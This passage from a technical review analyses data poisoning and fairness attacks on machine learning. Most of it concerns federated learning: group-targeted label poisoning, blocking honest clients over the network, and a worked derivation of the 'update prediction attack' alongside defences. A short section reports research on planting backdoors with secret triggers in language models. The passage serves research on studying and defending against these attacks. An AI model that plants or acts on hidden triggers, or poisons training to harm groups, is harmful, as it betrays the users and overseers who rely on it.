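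The attacks targeted 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset. When the two classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to poison. In one such dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed for the hardest illustrated group was 3.5% of the number of clean examples. Difficulty varied much more when the classes were well separated, ranging from about 5% to almost 36% in one such dataset.

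Neither the size of a group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty. The best predictor was

$$\min_{h\,:\,\text{error on }S\,\ge\,1/2} L(h)\;-\;L(f),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the clean training data, $f$ is the clean model and $h$ ranges over models that are wrong about at least half of the group. (In practice they searched a limited set of such models.) If this difference is small, some model fails the group but is nearly as good as $f$ for everyone else, and the attacker can reach it without much opposition from the clean data. A group at the edge of the data tends to be easy to attack for this reason. A group surrounded by similar examples with the same label is harder, because a boundary that cuts it off also misclassifies its neighbours. Two groups in one dataset were about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly,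 but one took twice as many poisoned examples as the other.

Defenders would find it hard to pick out the most vulnerable groups from a list of attributes. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs who earned $50,000 or less. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified everyone in both correctly. The only difference was their recorded relationship status, which was "unmarried" for one group and "not in family" for the other. Attacking the "unmarried" group took poisoned examples equal to 2% of the training set (roughly 300), while attacking the other took 7% (roughly 1,100).

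Later work on individual examples found similar variation in neural networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to make a model mistake each of 100 photographs of planes for each of the nine other classes in CIFAR-10. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every trial, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

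Images that a clean model classified correctly throughout training, over many training runs, were harder to poison. Rose and colleagues found that clean accuracy doesn't predict a group's vulnerability, but they measured the accuracy of one finished model, which can't distinguish an image that the model always gets right from one that it got right only at the end. Xu and colleagues also measure how large a training step it takes to change the model's answer for an image. Like the loss difference, this measures how far the attacker has to move the model.

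### Are larger models more exposed?

Jagielski and colleagues noticed that their attacks generally did more damage to larger models. In *Fragile Giants* (2024), Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues tested this with 1,626 poisoning experiments. They trained simple networks of various sizes on Adult, four language models on CivilComments (internet comments to classify as toxic or not) and three image models on CelebA (photographs of celebrities). They defined groups by attributes and flipped the labels of existing examples, so $\alpha=2$ meant that two thirds of a group's labels were false.

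At that strength, the average target damage was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. At $\alpha=1$, the difference on CelebA disappeared.

The effect of model size depended on the size of the group:

- The smallest groups suffered little in any model. The average damage was 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.
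- Medium-sized groups showed the largest differences. For 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, the damage was 2 points in the smallest language model and 82 in a larger one.
- Large groups suffered heavily in every model, and at $\alpha=2$ the models differed by only one or two points.

The result for the smallest groups is evidence against local dependence. A locally dependent learner would have followed the false labels, which were in the majority, and misclassified the whole group. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models failed to generalise from so few examples to the rest of the group. They also found more damage on Adult, where a person's sex and education are part of the input, than on CelebA, where the model has to infer hair colour or age from an image.

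Gupta and colleagues found a relationship between a group's size and its vulnerability, while Rose and colleagues did not. The studies used different models and also measured vulnerability differently. Gupta and colleagues scaled each attack to the size of the group, so a small group received few false labels. Rose and colleagues let the attacker use as many poisoned examples as it needed. A small group may therefore withstand an attack scaled to its size but still be easy to harm, if a few hundred extra examples are enough.

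The newer evidence on model size comes from attacks with secret inputs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data. *Winter Soldier* (2025) trained three models to give a secret response to a secret sequence. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, seemed the most sensitive.

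Clean data do little to correct attacks of this kind. When an attack targets a group, however, the clean data usually include true labels for that group, so a constant number of poisoned examples may not be enough to harm it as the dataset grows. Most of the evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to attacks on groups still comes from *Fragile Giants*, whose models are small by current standards (the largest image model has 45 million parameters).

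### Harming a group by blocking honest clients

False labels may do less damage in federated learning. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites a study in which this kind of poisoning was largely ineffective because averaging diluted it. But an attacker can also harm a group without false data, by stopping honest updates about the group from reaching the server.

Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who can block clients' internet traffic, for example by taking over a router or jamming a wireless signal. They mention a government that wants to censor a minority language in a word-prediction model. Every update the server receives is honest, so inspecting them would reveal nothing malicious.

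The attacker first has to find the clients that help the model with the target group. If the traffic is encrypted, it can see who takes part in a round but not what they send. It can join as an ordinary client, however, and so receives the global model $G_t$ every round. With some examples $D^*$ of the target group, it calculates how much the last round reduced the loss $\ell$ on them:

$$L_t=\ell(G_{t-1},D^*)-\ell(G_t,D^*).$$

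It credits this number to every client in the round. After many rounds, it averages each client's credits and blocks the clients with the highest averages. A client with no data on the group sometimes gets credit for a good round, but its average falls when it takes part in rounds that make the model worse for the group.

Severi and colleagues tested this on DBPedia, a dataset of short texts in 14 categories. They divided it among 60 clients, 15 of which had texts in the target category, and the server picked ten clients per round. After 70 rounds, the method had identified almost 12 of those 15 clients on average. In one experiment, the attacker started blocking five clients after 30 rounds. By round 200, accuracy on the target category was 6%, compared with 53% without an attack and 54% when the attacker blocked five clients at random. For another category, accuracy fell from 87% to 22%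 after 300 rounds, while overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

An attacker can do harm without seeing the whole network. On a dataset of clothing images, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) also found that, in a network of vehicles with no central server, jamming the most useful participants did more harm than jamming random ones.

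### Why groups that few clients hold are the most exposed

Suppose the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, and 15 clients hold data on a group. In 18% of rounds, the server receives no updates trained on that group's data. If an attacker blocks ten of the 15, this rises to 58%. If only three clients hold such data, the share is already 73% without an attack, and an attacker can cut the group off by blocking three clients instead of 15.

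In an experiment on handwritten digits, Severi and colleagues varied how many clients held the target digit. When 15 of 100 clients held it and the attacker blocked ten of them from the start, accuracy on the digit fell from 80% to 40%. When nine clients held it and the attacker blocked six, accuracy fell from 66% to 23%. With fewer clients holding the digit, accuracy was lower before the attack, and the attacker could cause a similar drop by blocking fewer clients.

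Other clients can make up for a missing one only if they have similar data. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found that losing a participant did less harm when more of the others had similar data, and notes that the others are unlikely to make up for classes that only one participant holds. *Asynchronous Personalized Federated Learning through Global Memorization* (2025) calls these monopoly classes, and gives the example of a hospital that leaves the network when no other hospital in it treats a certain rare condition. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that clients may withdraw on purpose at a critical stage. A hospital that did so could reduce the model's accuracy for its patient group without sending any false updates.

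Ordinary outages can have the same effect. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) examined records of 1,000 devices and found that over 60% were available less than half the time. Devices with similar data often go offline together. Phones in one time zone, for instance, may hold most of the messages in a certain language. When Behfar and Mortier simulated such outages with ten clients, whole sets of classes disappeared from training at once. Average accuracy hardly changed as long as enough clients stayed online, but the average excluded classes with no active client. A server that measured accuracy this way would also miss a blocking attack.

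### Up-sampling helpful clients

In Severi and colleagues' remedy, called up-sampling, the server uses the attacker's own method to identify the clients whose updates most improve accuracy on the group, then picks them more often. In their experiments, the server doubled these clients' chance of selection and lowered everyone else's. If 15 of 60 clients are helpful and the server picks ten per round, up-sampling raises the average number of helpful clients picked from 2.5 to nearly five.

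Unlike an attacker who faces encrypted traffic, the server can measure each client's update separately. In the DBPedia experiment where the attack had reduced accuracy from 87% to 22%, up-sampling raised it to 97%. This was higher than before the attack because the server had been receiving too few updates from the up-sampled clients even when nobody was blocking them. Behfar and Mortier propose a related remedy for outages, in which the server also considers how likely each device is to be available and which devices tend to fail together.

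Up-sampling alone did not work when the attacker also controlled five clients that sent poisoned updates. Accuracy on the same category was 0% with no defence, 5% with up-sampling alone, and 0% with clipping alone. Clipping shrinks any update above a set size. With both defences, accuracy was 95%, because clipping limited the poisoned updates and up-sampling brought in more updates from honest clients.

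The remedy requires labelled examples of the group, so the server has to know in advance which group to protect. It also requires updates from some helpful clients to reach the server. In the tests of up-sampling, the attacker tried to block a third or two thirds of the clients that held the target class. If it blocked all of them, the server would have none left to pick. Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting new clients with data on the group, but there may be none to recruit if, for example, only one hospital treats a condition.

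Privacy protection can also weaken up-sampling as a remedy. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, shows the server only the combined update, so the server has no better information than the attacker. For a digit that nine clients held, the attack reduced accuracy from 66% to 52%. Up-sampling raised it to 76% when the server could see individual updates, but only to 67% when it could not.

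## The update prediction attack, step by step

A client that knows what the others will send can set the weighted average to any value it chooses. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, with one line of algebra, for every rule that adds up the clients' contributions with fixed non-zero weights. Their attacker can see the other clients' contributions, but Rance and Svoboda's attacker has to predict them, so they call their method the update prediction attack.

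### What the attacker sends

Let client 0 be the attacker, with $n_0$ of the $n$ examples, and let $\bar c$ be the average of the honest clients' models, weighted by how much data each holds. FedAvg then computes

$$G_{t+1}=\frac{n_0}{n}\,c_0+\frac{n-n_0}{n}\,\bar c .$$

The attacker wants the result to be $x$, a model that works well only on the data it favours. If it knew $\bar c$, it could solve the equation for $c_0$. It uses an estimate $w$ instead and sends

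$$c_0=\frac{n}{n_0}\,x-\frac{n-n_0}{n_0}\,w .$$

Putting this into the first equation gives the new global model:

$$G_{t+1}=x+\frac{n-n_0}{n}\,(\bar c-w).$$

The global model therefore misses the target by slightly less than the difference between $w$ and the honest average. The attacker multiplies this prediction error by a large number when it computes $c_0$, but the server divides it by a similar number when it takes the average.

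In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. It receives the global model $G_t$, like every other client.
2. It trains one copy on the favoured data $D_T$ alone, which gives $x$.
3. It trains a second copy on data that resemble all the clients' data taken together, which gives $w$.
4. It estimates how much data the other clients hold, computes $c_0$ and sends it.

The third step can take very little computation. In their experiments, Rance and Svoboda set $w$ to the model that the malicious client would have sent if it had been honest. The attacker then does a client's normal work plus one extra training run.

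### An example with one parameter

Three clients hold equal amounts of data, so $n/n_0=3$ and the attacker sends $3x-2w$. The global model is 1.0. The two honest clients send 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.2, and the attacker wants the global model to be 0.6.

| What the attacker does | Value it uses for $w$ | What it sends | New global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the target itself | none | 0.6 | 1.00 |
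| Assumes the honest clients won't move | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.73 |
| Predicts half of their movement | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Predicts their average exactly | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.60 |

If the attacker sends the target itself, 0.6, the model stays at 1.0, because the honest clients pull it up as far as the attacker pulls it down. If the attacker predicts the honest clients' values exactly and sends −0.6 instead, the average is (−0.6 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 3 = 0.6, which is the target.

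The formula for $c_0$ can also be written as $w-\frac{n}{n_0}(w-x)$. The attacker starts at the predicted honest average $w$ and moves past the target $x$, covering $n/n_0$ times the distance from $w$ to $x$. With the same numbers but ten equal clients, the attacker would send −4.8, and with 100 clients −58.8. In a real network, $x$ and $w$ are long vectors of parameters, and Rance and Svoboda say that the angle between them tends to be small, so the submission is less extreme than these examples suggest.

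Their 2023 preprint considers how large an update the attacker has to send. Suppose the change the attacker wants in the global model is as large as the change it expects from the honest clients. If the two changes point in the same direction, an update of ordinary size is enough. With ten equal clients, the update has to be about 13 times as large if the changes are at right angles, and 19 times as large if they are opposite. The preprint concludes that the attacker would have to limit the size of its updates to get past a server that checks for large ones.

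### Data sizes

The attacker needs the ratio $n/n_0$, which the server may not publish. If its estimate is too low, the global model stops short of the target. In the example above, an attacker that assumed there were two clients instead of three would send 0.0, and the average would be 0.8. If it assumed there were four, it would send −1.2 and overshoot to 0.4. Rance and Svoboda suggest starting with a low estimate and raising it every round until the attack works. The attacker can check its progress on each new global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had proposed the same gradual increase for backdoors, and found that backdoor accuracy was high even when the scaling was too weak to replace the global model fully.

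An attacker that can lie about how much data it has doesn't need to send an extreme update. Suppose each of the three clients has 100 records but the attacker reports 400. The ratio $n/n_0$ falls to 600/400 = 1.5, and the attacker sends 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.3. FedAvg then returns (4 × 0.3 + 1.1 + 1.3)/6 = 0.6, as before. For this reason, *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) calls weighting by data size unsafe without further precautions and studies only unweighted averages.

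Controlling more clients helps in the same way. If the attacker controls three of the 30 clients instead of one, $n/n_0$ falls from 30 to 10, and each malicious client needs to send only −4.8 instead of −16.8.

### Why model replacement needs convergence

The second row of the table is model replacement, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method for planting backdoors. In symbols, their attacker sends

$$c_0=\frac{n}{n_0}(x-G_t)+G_t .$$

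This is the update prediction attack with $w=G_t$. Rance and Svoboda describe it as the special case in which the attacker assumes that the other clients' updates have length zero. The global model becomes

$$G_{t+1}=x+\sum_{i\ge 1}\frac{n_i}{n}\,(c_i-G_t),$$

so it misses the target by the whole of the honest clients' combined change. In the example this is (0.1 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.13.

When training has nearly converged, the honest clients' updates mostly cancel out, so the global model lands close to the attacker's target. Early in training, those updates are large and point in similar directions, so the model lands further away. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that their method, model replacement, works in any round but better near convergence, and that a backdoor planted in the very early rounds soon disappears. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji,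 Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) make the stronger claim that model replacement is ineffective before convergence.

A fairness attack can't wait for convergence, because the honest clients move the global model back further as it approaches the attacker's target. Suppose that in the example one honest client's data favour a value of 1.2 and the other's favour 1.6, and that local training takes each client halfway from the global model to its own value, which is how they got from 1.0 to 1.1 and 1.3. If the attack brings the global model down to 0.6, they will next send 0.9 and 1.1, an average change of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The assumption that honest clients will stay still therefore becomes less accurate as the attack succeeds.

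An attacker that used model replacement in every round, always aiming for 0.6, would get 0.73, then 0.82, then 0.79, and the model would settle at 0.80. There the honest clients' changes are large enough to keep it 0.2 above the target for good. With exact predictions, the attacker would send −0.6 in the first round and −0.2 in every later one, and the model would stay at 0.6. (The target is fixed here to keep the arithmetic simple. Rance and Svoboda's attacker trains a new $x$ from the latest global model each round.)

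If the predictions are exact, the honest clients also contribute nothing to the global model. Each global model is then the previous one trained further on $D_T$ by the attacker alone. It can learn about the favoured data only from the attacker's own examples, which may be one reason accuracy on the favoured classes also fell in some of the 2023 experiments.

### The theorem on prediction error

Rance and Svoboda prove that under certain conditions the average of honestly trained models varies little, so that it should be possible to predict. The proof assumes the following:

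- Each client's loss $f$ is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. For some $\mu>0$ and all $x$ and $y$, $f(x)\ge f(y)+\nabla f(y)^{T}(x-y)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2$.
- The slope of the loss changes at a limited rate, and near its lowest point the loss is close to a quadratic function.
- Each training step uses a random batch of examples. The resulting errors in the slope average out to zero, and their covariance settles down to a fixed matrix.
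- The size of the training steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of steps so far.
- No client holds more than $h$ times the average amount of data, or $m n_i\le hn$ for all $m$ clients. With ten clients and $h=2$, for example, none may hold more than 20% of the data.

Let $c_i^*$ be the model that fits client $i$'s data best, $e$ the number of passes that each client makes over its data, and $b$ the batch size. When $e$ and $b$ are large, the theorem states that FedAvg's result is approximately normally distributed,

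$$G\sim N\Big(\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}c_i^*,\;M\Big),\qquad M_{pq}=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt[4]{e\,n\,m^3 b^7}}\right).$$

The honest average is close to the weighted average of the clients' own best models. The deviation is smaller if the clients train for longer, use larger batches, hold more data or are more numerous. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a large deviation by the variance divided by the square of the deviation. Rance and Svoboda use it to conclude that the probability of a prediction error above $\gamma$ is $O\big(1/\sqrt[4]{e\,n\,m^3b^7\gamma^8}\big)$.

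The proof has two parts. The first is a central limit theorem from *Revisiting the central limit theorems for the SGD-type methods* (Li, Xiao and Yang, 2022) for a single model trained on random batches. As the number of steps $k$ grows, the difference between the trained model and the best model, divided by the square root of the current step size, approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance. The second part averages $m$ such models, trained independently. This part needs the limit on data sizes, because if one client held nearly all the data, averaging would hardly reduce the random error from that client's model.

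The exponents in the theorem look wrong. By Li and colleagues' result, the covariance shrinks in proportion to the step size, and so as $k^{-1/2}$. Rance and Svoboda use $k^{-1/4}$, which is the rate for the standard deviation. They also divide the covariance by $b^2$, although averaging $b$ independent slopes divides it only by $b$. Correcting both gives

$$M_{pq}=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{e\,n\,m\,b}}\right).$$

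The variance still shrinks with all four quantities, so the argument for the attack survives. But the bound now halves with four times as much data instead of 16 times, and larger batches help much less than the original formula suggests. (Rance and Svoboda also print the condition that the loss is nearly quadratic with an exponent of $1-p_0$, where Li and colleagues have $1+p_0$.)

### What the theorem leaves out

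The only random errors in the proof come from how examples are split into batches. Each client's dataset is fixed, and so is its best model. The attacker faces another source of error, because two clients with different random samples from the same population will have slightly different best models, however long they train.

The theorem is about the honest average, but the attacker's $w$ has random errors of its own, and these are usually larger. Suppose that there are $m$ equal clients, that a model trained on one client's data has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the attacker has one client's worth of data. The variance of the prediction error is then

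$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m-1}+\sigma^2 .$$

The first term comes from the honest average and the second from $w$. With ten clients, $w$ accounts for 90% of the total. Adding honest clients makes their average steadier, but the attacker can't improve $w$ without more data. The 2023 preprint gives a similar explanation for why the attack worked better with three clients than with ten or 30. The researchers divided one dataset among the clients, so each client had more data when there were only three, which made the prediction more reliable.

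The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex. Rance and Svoboda acknowledge this and argue that the attack should still work when the loss is smooth enough and the batches are large, because the attacker knows which parameters the honest clients start from. This shared starting point probably matters more in practice than the theorem. The theorem describes clients that train almost to convergence, but clients often make only a few passes over their data in a round, so their models don't move far apart.

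Another limit is that the theorem bounds the variance of each parameter separately, but the errors add up across parameters. An error of 0.001 in each of the 1,663,370 parameters of McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network would put the whole model at a Euclidean distance of about 1.3 from the prediction.

### The bias from heterogeneity

The attack also assumes that $w$ is right on average. Rance and Svoboda say this is false when clients hold different kinds of data, because a single model trained on everyone's data has no client drift.

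The two clients from the earlier example of drift, with losses $x^2$ and $9(x-1)^2$, show how large the difference can be. Suppose the global model is at 0.9, which minimizes their combined loss, and the attacker has a perfect copy of both clients' data. Its $w$ stays at 0.9 because training on the pooled data can't improve it. If each client takes one training step of size 0.01, they send 0.882 and 0.918, which also average 0.9. But if each takes 20 steps, they send about 0.601 and 0.998, which average about 0.80. The attacker's prediction is then off by about 0.1, and more data wouldn't reduce the error because the attacker already has all of it.

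Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, derive a general formula for where this effect eventually leads. They assume strongly convex losses and equally weighted clients. If each of $N$ clients takes $H$ steps of size $\gamma$ per round, without random errors, FedAvg settles at a distance of

$$\frac{\gamma(H-1)}{2}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{c=1}^{N}\nabla^2 f(\theta^*)^{-1}\big(\nabla^2 f_c(\theta^*)-\nabla^2 f(\theta^*)\big)\nabla f_c(\theta^*)$$

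from the pooled optimum $\theta^*$, plus smaller terms. Here $f_c$ is client $c$'s loss and $f$ the average loss. The gradient $\nabla f_c(\theta^*)$ measures how strongly client $c$ would like to move away from the pooled optimum, and the difference in brackets measures how much more or less sharply its loss curves than the average.

The bias is zero if clients take one step per round, and grows with the number of steps. To a first approximation, it also disappears if all the clients' losses have the same curvature, even if they favour different values. The honest clients in the example with 1.2 and 1.6 have the same curvature, since both move halfway from 1.0 to their own value. They reach 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.2. A model trained on their pooled data would move halfway from 1.0 to 1.4, so it would predict this average exactly.

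Even clients with identical losses don't settle exactly at the best model. Tang and Peng (2026), in *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning*, show that random errors in training shift the average when the step size stays constant. One part of the shift shrinks as the number of clients grows, but another part, proportional to $\gamma^2(H-1)$, does not. The shift matters little to an attacker that copies the honest clients' training settings, because $w$ then has the same bias as their models. It would matter if the attacker trained $w$ for much longer, hoping for a better estimate.

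Rance and Svoboda mention that the attacker could remove the bias from heterogeneity by simulating the federated training process locally. They didn't find this necessary, because a $w$ trained in the ordinary way was good enough in their experiments. A simulation would also require the attacker to guess how the data are divided among the clients.

### Does the attacker have the right data?

Heterogeneity causes a more basic problem when the attacker lacks the data it wants the model to fail on. To predict the honest clients' updates, the attacker needs data like theirs. In Rance and Svoboda's main experiments, every client held a random share of the same dataset, so any client's data would do. But a drug company that wants to harm its competitors has no records of their drugs. If it trained $w$ on its own records, the prediction would omit the corrections its competitors will make for their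 own drugs, which are the changes the company most needs to cancel.

The attacker might get around this by looking at earlier rounds. Once it has received $G_{t+1}$, it can work out what the honest clients' average was:

$$\bar c=\frac{n\,G_{t+1}-n_0\,c_0}{n-n_0}.$$

In the example, an attacker that predicted 1.1 and sent −0.4 would receive 0.67, and could calculate that the honest clients' true average was (2.0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2. It could then assume they will make the same change in the next round.

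Bhagoji and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a different aim. One malicious client out of ten tried to make a clothing image classifier mistake a particular sandal for a sneaker. It used the previous round to estimate the other clients' combined update. When it started its own training from the point it expected the others to reach, the attack worked faster. By the second round, the model's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.82, compared with 0.63 without the estimate. When it instead trained first and then subtracted the estimate from its update, the attack was less successful and also interfered with the global model's convergence.

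The second method uses the same algebra as the update prediction attack, so its failure is some evidence against predicting updates from the previous round. But Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker needed the model to stay accurate on everything except one image, and cancelling the honest updates removes the training that keeps it accurate. A fairness attacker wants to remove that training, at least for the data outside $D_T$. The previous round should also be a better guide once a fairness attack is under way, because the honest clients have to correct much the same damage every round. This is an inference, and Rance and Svoboda did not test an estimate based on the previous round.

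### The attack plans one round ahead

Wen and colleagues describe earlier backdoor attacks as having a "greedy objective", because the attacker chooses the update that works best at the current stage and ignores what other clients will do later. Rance and Svoboda use "greedy" for a defence with the same short horizon, but the word also fits their attack, because the attacker chooses $c_0$ so that the next global model will be $x$. The formula does not account for how long the model will stay at $x$, and the attacker must repeat this in the next round.

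How often a malicious client can carry out the attack depends on the system. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a server which picks a few thousand devices out of hundreds of millions is unlikely to pick the same one twice. When the clients are institutions, most of them usually take part in every round, so a malicious one can repeat the attack.

If the attacker stops, strong convexity guarantees that the damage will fade. Mangold and colleagues show that, without random errors and with small enough steps, the squared distance between the global model and the point where FedAvg settles is multiplied by at most $(1-\gamma\mu)^{H}$ each round. With $\gamma\mu=0.01$ and ten steps per round, at most about 8% of the displacement would remain after 50 rounds. Rance and Svoboda assume strong convexity to show that honest clients are predictable, but the same assumption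 implies that the attack can't have a lasting effect. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, so the damage might last longer in them.

Wen and colleagues' alternative, which they call Anticipate, looks several rounds ahead. Before it sends anything, the attacker uses its own data to simulate a few honest clients over the next $k$ rounds. It then adjusts its update to minimise the total loss over all the simulated global models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

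$$\min_{\theta_{\text{mal}}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}\big(D_b,\theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big)+L\big(D_c,\theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big)\Big].$$

The first term measures how well the backdoor works on the attacker's backdoored data $D_b$, and the second measures how well the model does on ordinary data $D_c$. This lets the attacker learn which parts of its update the other clients would overwrite, so it can put the backdoor in other parts.

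In one test, the attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random, and the server limited the size of every update. Of the 20,000 contributions, 100 were malicious. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an attacker that did not look ahead.

The rest of this paragraph is inference about fairness attacks, because Wen and colleagues tested only backdoors, and Rance and Svoboda tested only an attack with a one-round horizon. An attacker that can't take part in every round might gain by aiming for a value beyond its target. Suppose the attacker in the example takes part in only the first of every three rounds, and the server averages the two honest clients in the others. If it aims for 0.6, the global model goes to 0.6, then 1.0, then 1.2, an average of 0.93. To bring the average down to 0.6, it would have to aim for 0.03, after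 which the model would go to 0.71 and 1.06. But it would have to send −2.3 in the first round instead of −0.6, which a server that checks for large updates could spot more easily.

In a neural network, many different sets of parameters make the model fail on the same group, and honest clients may repair some of them more slowly than others. An attacker that simulated future rounds could search for an $x$ that takes a long time to repair. If many clients hold data on the harmed group, the attacker would have less scope for this than a backdoor attacker, so planning ahead is likely to help it most when few clients hold data on the group.

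## What the experiments show and which deployments they resemble

Rance and Svoboda tested the update prediction attack on three tasks: predicting incomes in the Adult dataset (which they call Census), classifying photographs in CIFAR-10, and predicting the next word of Reddit comments. The Census and CIFAR-10 tests had ten clients, all of which trained in every round. The Reddit test had 10,000 clients, 100 of which trained in each round. One client was malicious. They split the data at random, so every client had a similar mix of data.

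The attacker built its target model differently for each task. For CIFAR-10, it trained on only images of planes and cars. For the other two tasks, according to Rance's dissertation, it falsified the data by labelling every woman in the census records as earning $50,000 or less and putting a full stop after every "I" in the Reddit comments.

These are the results without any defence:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on favoured data | Accuracy on harmed data | Rise in disparity (points) |
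|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.81% → 81.57% | 97.41% → 100% | 51.36% → 0.51% | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% → 17.90% | 96.05% → 89.50% | 91.79% → 0% | 85.24 |
| Reddit | 18.08% → 4.52% | 0% → 100% | 18.94% → 0% | 118.94 |

Disparity here is the accuracy on the favoured data minus the accuracy on the harmed data, so it can range from −100 to 100 and rise by more than 100 points. On Reddit it rose from −18.94 to 100. Under the usual definition, the absolute difference, it would have risen from 18.94 to 100, an increase of 81.06 points.

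The Reddit result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The accuracies on the favoured and harmed data average out to the overall accuracy only if the favoured data made up about 4.5% of the test set. The attacked model was right about that 4.5% and wrong about everything else, which is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of lowering accuracy after the word "I". Rance also reports that the language model was very sensitive to small changes in the attack's settings. An ordinary backdoor, which he planted for comparison, lowered overall accuracy by less than two points on Census and CIFAR-10 but reduced it to zero on Reddit. The Reddit test therefore shows that an attacker can break the model, but it is little evidence of whether the attacker can choose whom to harm.

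On CIFAR-10 the attacker clearly did choose, but the collapse in overall accuracy would expose the attack at once. Rance notes that the server still might not know which client was responsible.

### Whom the Census attack harmed

Only the Census attack looks like hard-to-notice harm to a demographic group, since overall accuracy fell by just 3.24 points. The figure of 53.44 comes from comparing two groups of women, although Rance and Svoboda describe the attack as reducing accuracy on records labelled female. The attack favours women who earn $50,000 or less and harms women who earn more. The attacked model classifies almost every woman as earning $50,000 or less, which is correct for most of them. Even before the attack, the model identified only about half of the high-earning women.

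The effect on men can be worked out from the size of the groups. The standard test set for this dataset has 10,860 men and 5,421 women, of whom 590 earn over $50,000. The published percentages fit these counts (0.51%, for example, is three women out of 590). If all the figures come from the same run, the accuracies were:

| Group | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Women earning over $50,000 | 51.4% | 0.5% |
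| Women earning $50,000 or less | 97.4% | 100% |
| All women | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| All men | 81.0% | 77.8% |

The attack lowered accuracy by about 3.2 points for both women and men, so it left the accuracy disparity between them at about 11 points, in women's favour.

Measured by equal opportunity difference, however, the attack worked. The share of high-earning women whom the model correctly identified fell from 51% to under 1%. For high-earning men the share must have stayed above 25%, because the model made about 2,400 mistakes on men and 3,256 men in the test set earn over $50,000. If a bank used such a model to approve loans, almost no woman who qualified would get one. A tester would notice this only by looking at high earners separately.

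Women are also a large group here, making up a third of the test set. High-earning women are only 3.6% of it, but with a random split each of the ten clients held records for roughly a hundred of them, so every honest client's updates counteracted the attack. A group whose records are held by only one or two clients should be easier to harm, for the reasons given earlier, but none of these three tests included such a group.

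### More clients, other averages and uneven data

In a 2023 preprint, Rance and Svoboda varied the number of clients in experiments on CIFAR-10, again with one attacker that favoured planes and cars. The attack began either in the first round or after 80 rounds of honest training.

| Clients | Attack | Favoured classes | Other classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 92.45% | 90.67% | 91.03% |
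| 3 | From round 80 | 93.35% | 0.34% | 18.94% |
| 3 | From the start | 89.65% | 0.06% | 17.89% |
| 10 | None | 94.35% | 90.19% | 91.02% |
| 10 | From round 80 | 91.60% | 0.73% | 18.90% |
| 10 | From the start | 78.25% | 0.03% | 15.67% |
| 30 | None | 91.30% | 85.67% | 86.87% |
| 30 | From round 80 | 87.05% | 0.11% | 17.50% |
| 30 | From the start | 84.00% | 0.06% | 16.85% |

One malicious client in 30 ruined accuracy on the eight classes the attacker did not favour as thoroughly as one in three did, because an attacker with a smaller share sends a larger update. Accuracy on the favoured classes was lower with more clients. Only the 30-client run satisfies the preprint's assumption that fewer than 10% of clients are malicious.

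The late start matters in practice because it means an attacker can join a system that already works well. Rance also tried switching the attack off partway through training. Accuracy on the harmed data then rose faster than it had at the beginning of training, so the model seems to have kept some of what it had learnt. This recovery fits the expectation that honest clients repair the damage once the attacker leaves. Recovery was faster still when the server used Krum, a rule that discards outlying models. He concludes that continuing to train an attacked model with Krum is better than starting again.

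Many real systems don't use the plain average. They combine it with a running record of earlier changes, called momentum, which smooths out the effect of any single round. Rance and Svoboda repeated the Census test with three rules of this kind and left the attack as it was:

| Rule | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on high-earning women | Rise in disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAdaGrad | 84.58% → 75.79% | 53.56% → 11.19% | 39.31 |
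| FedYogi | 78.72% → 80.78% | 10.17% → 1.69% | 8.11 |
| FedAdam | 84.50% → 80.14% | 49.83% → 6.61% | 44.27 |

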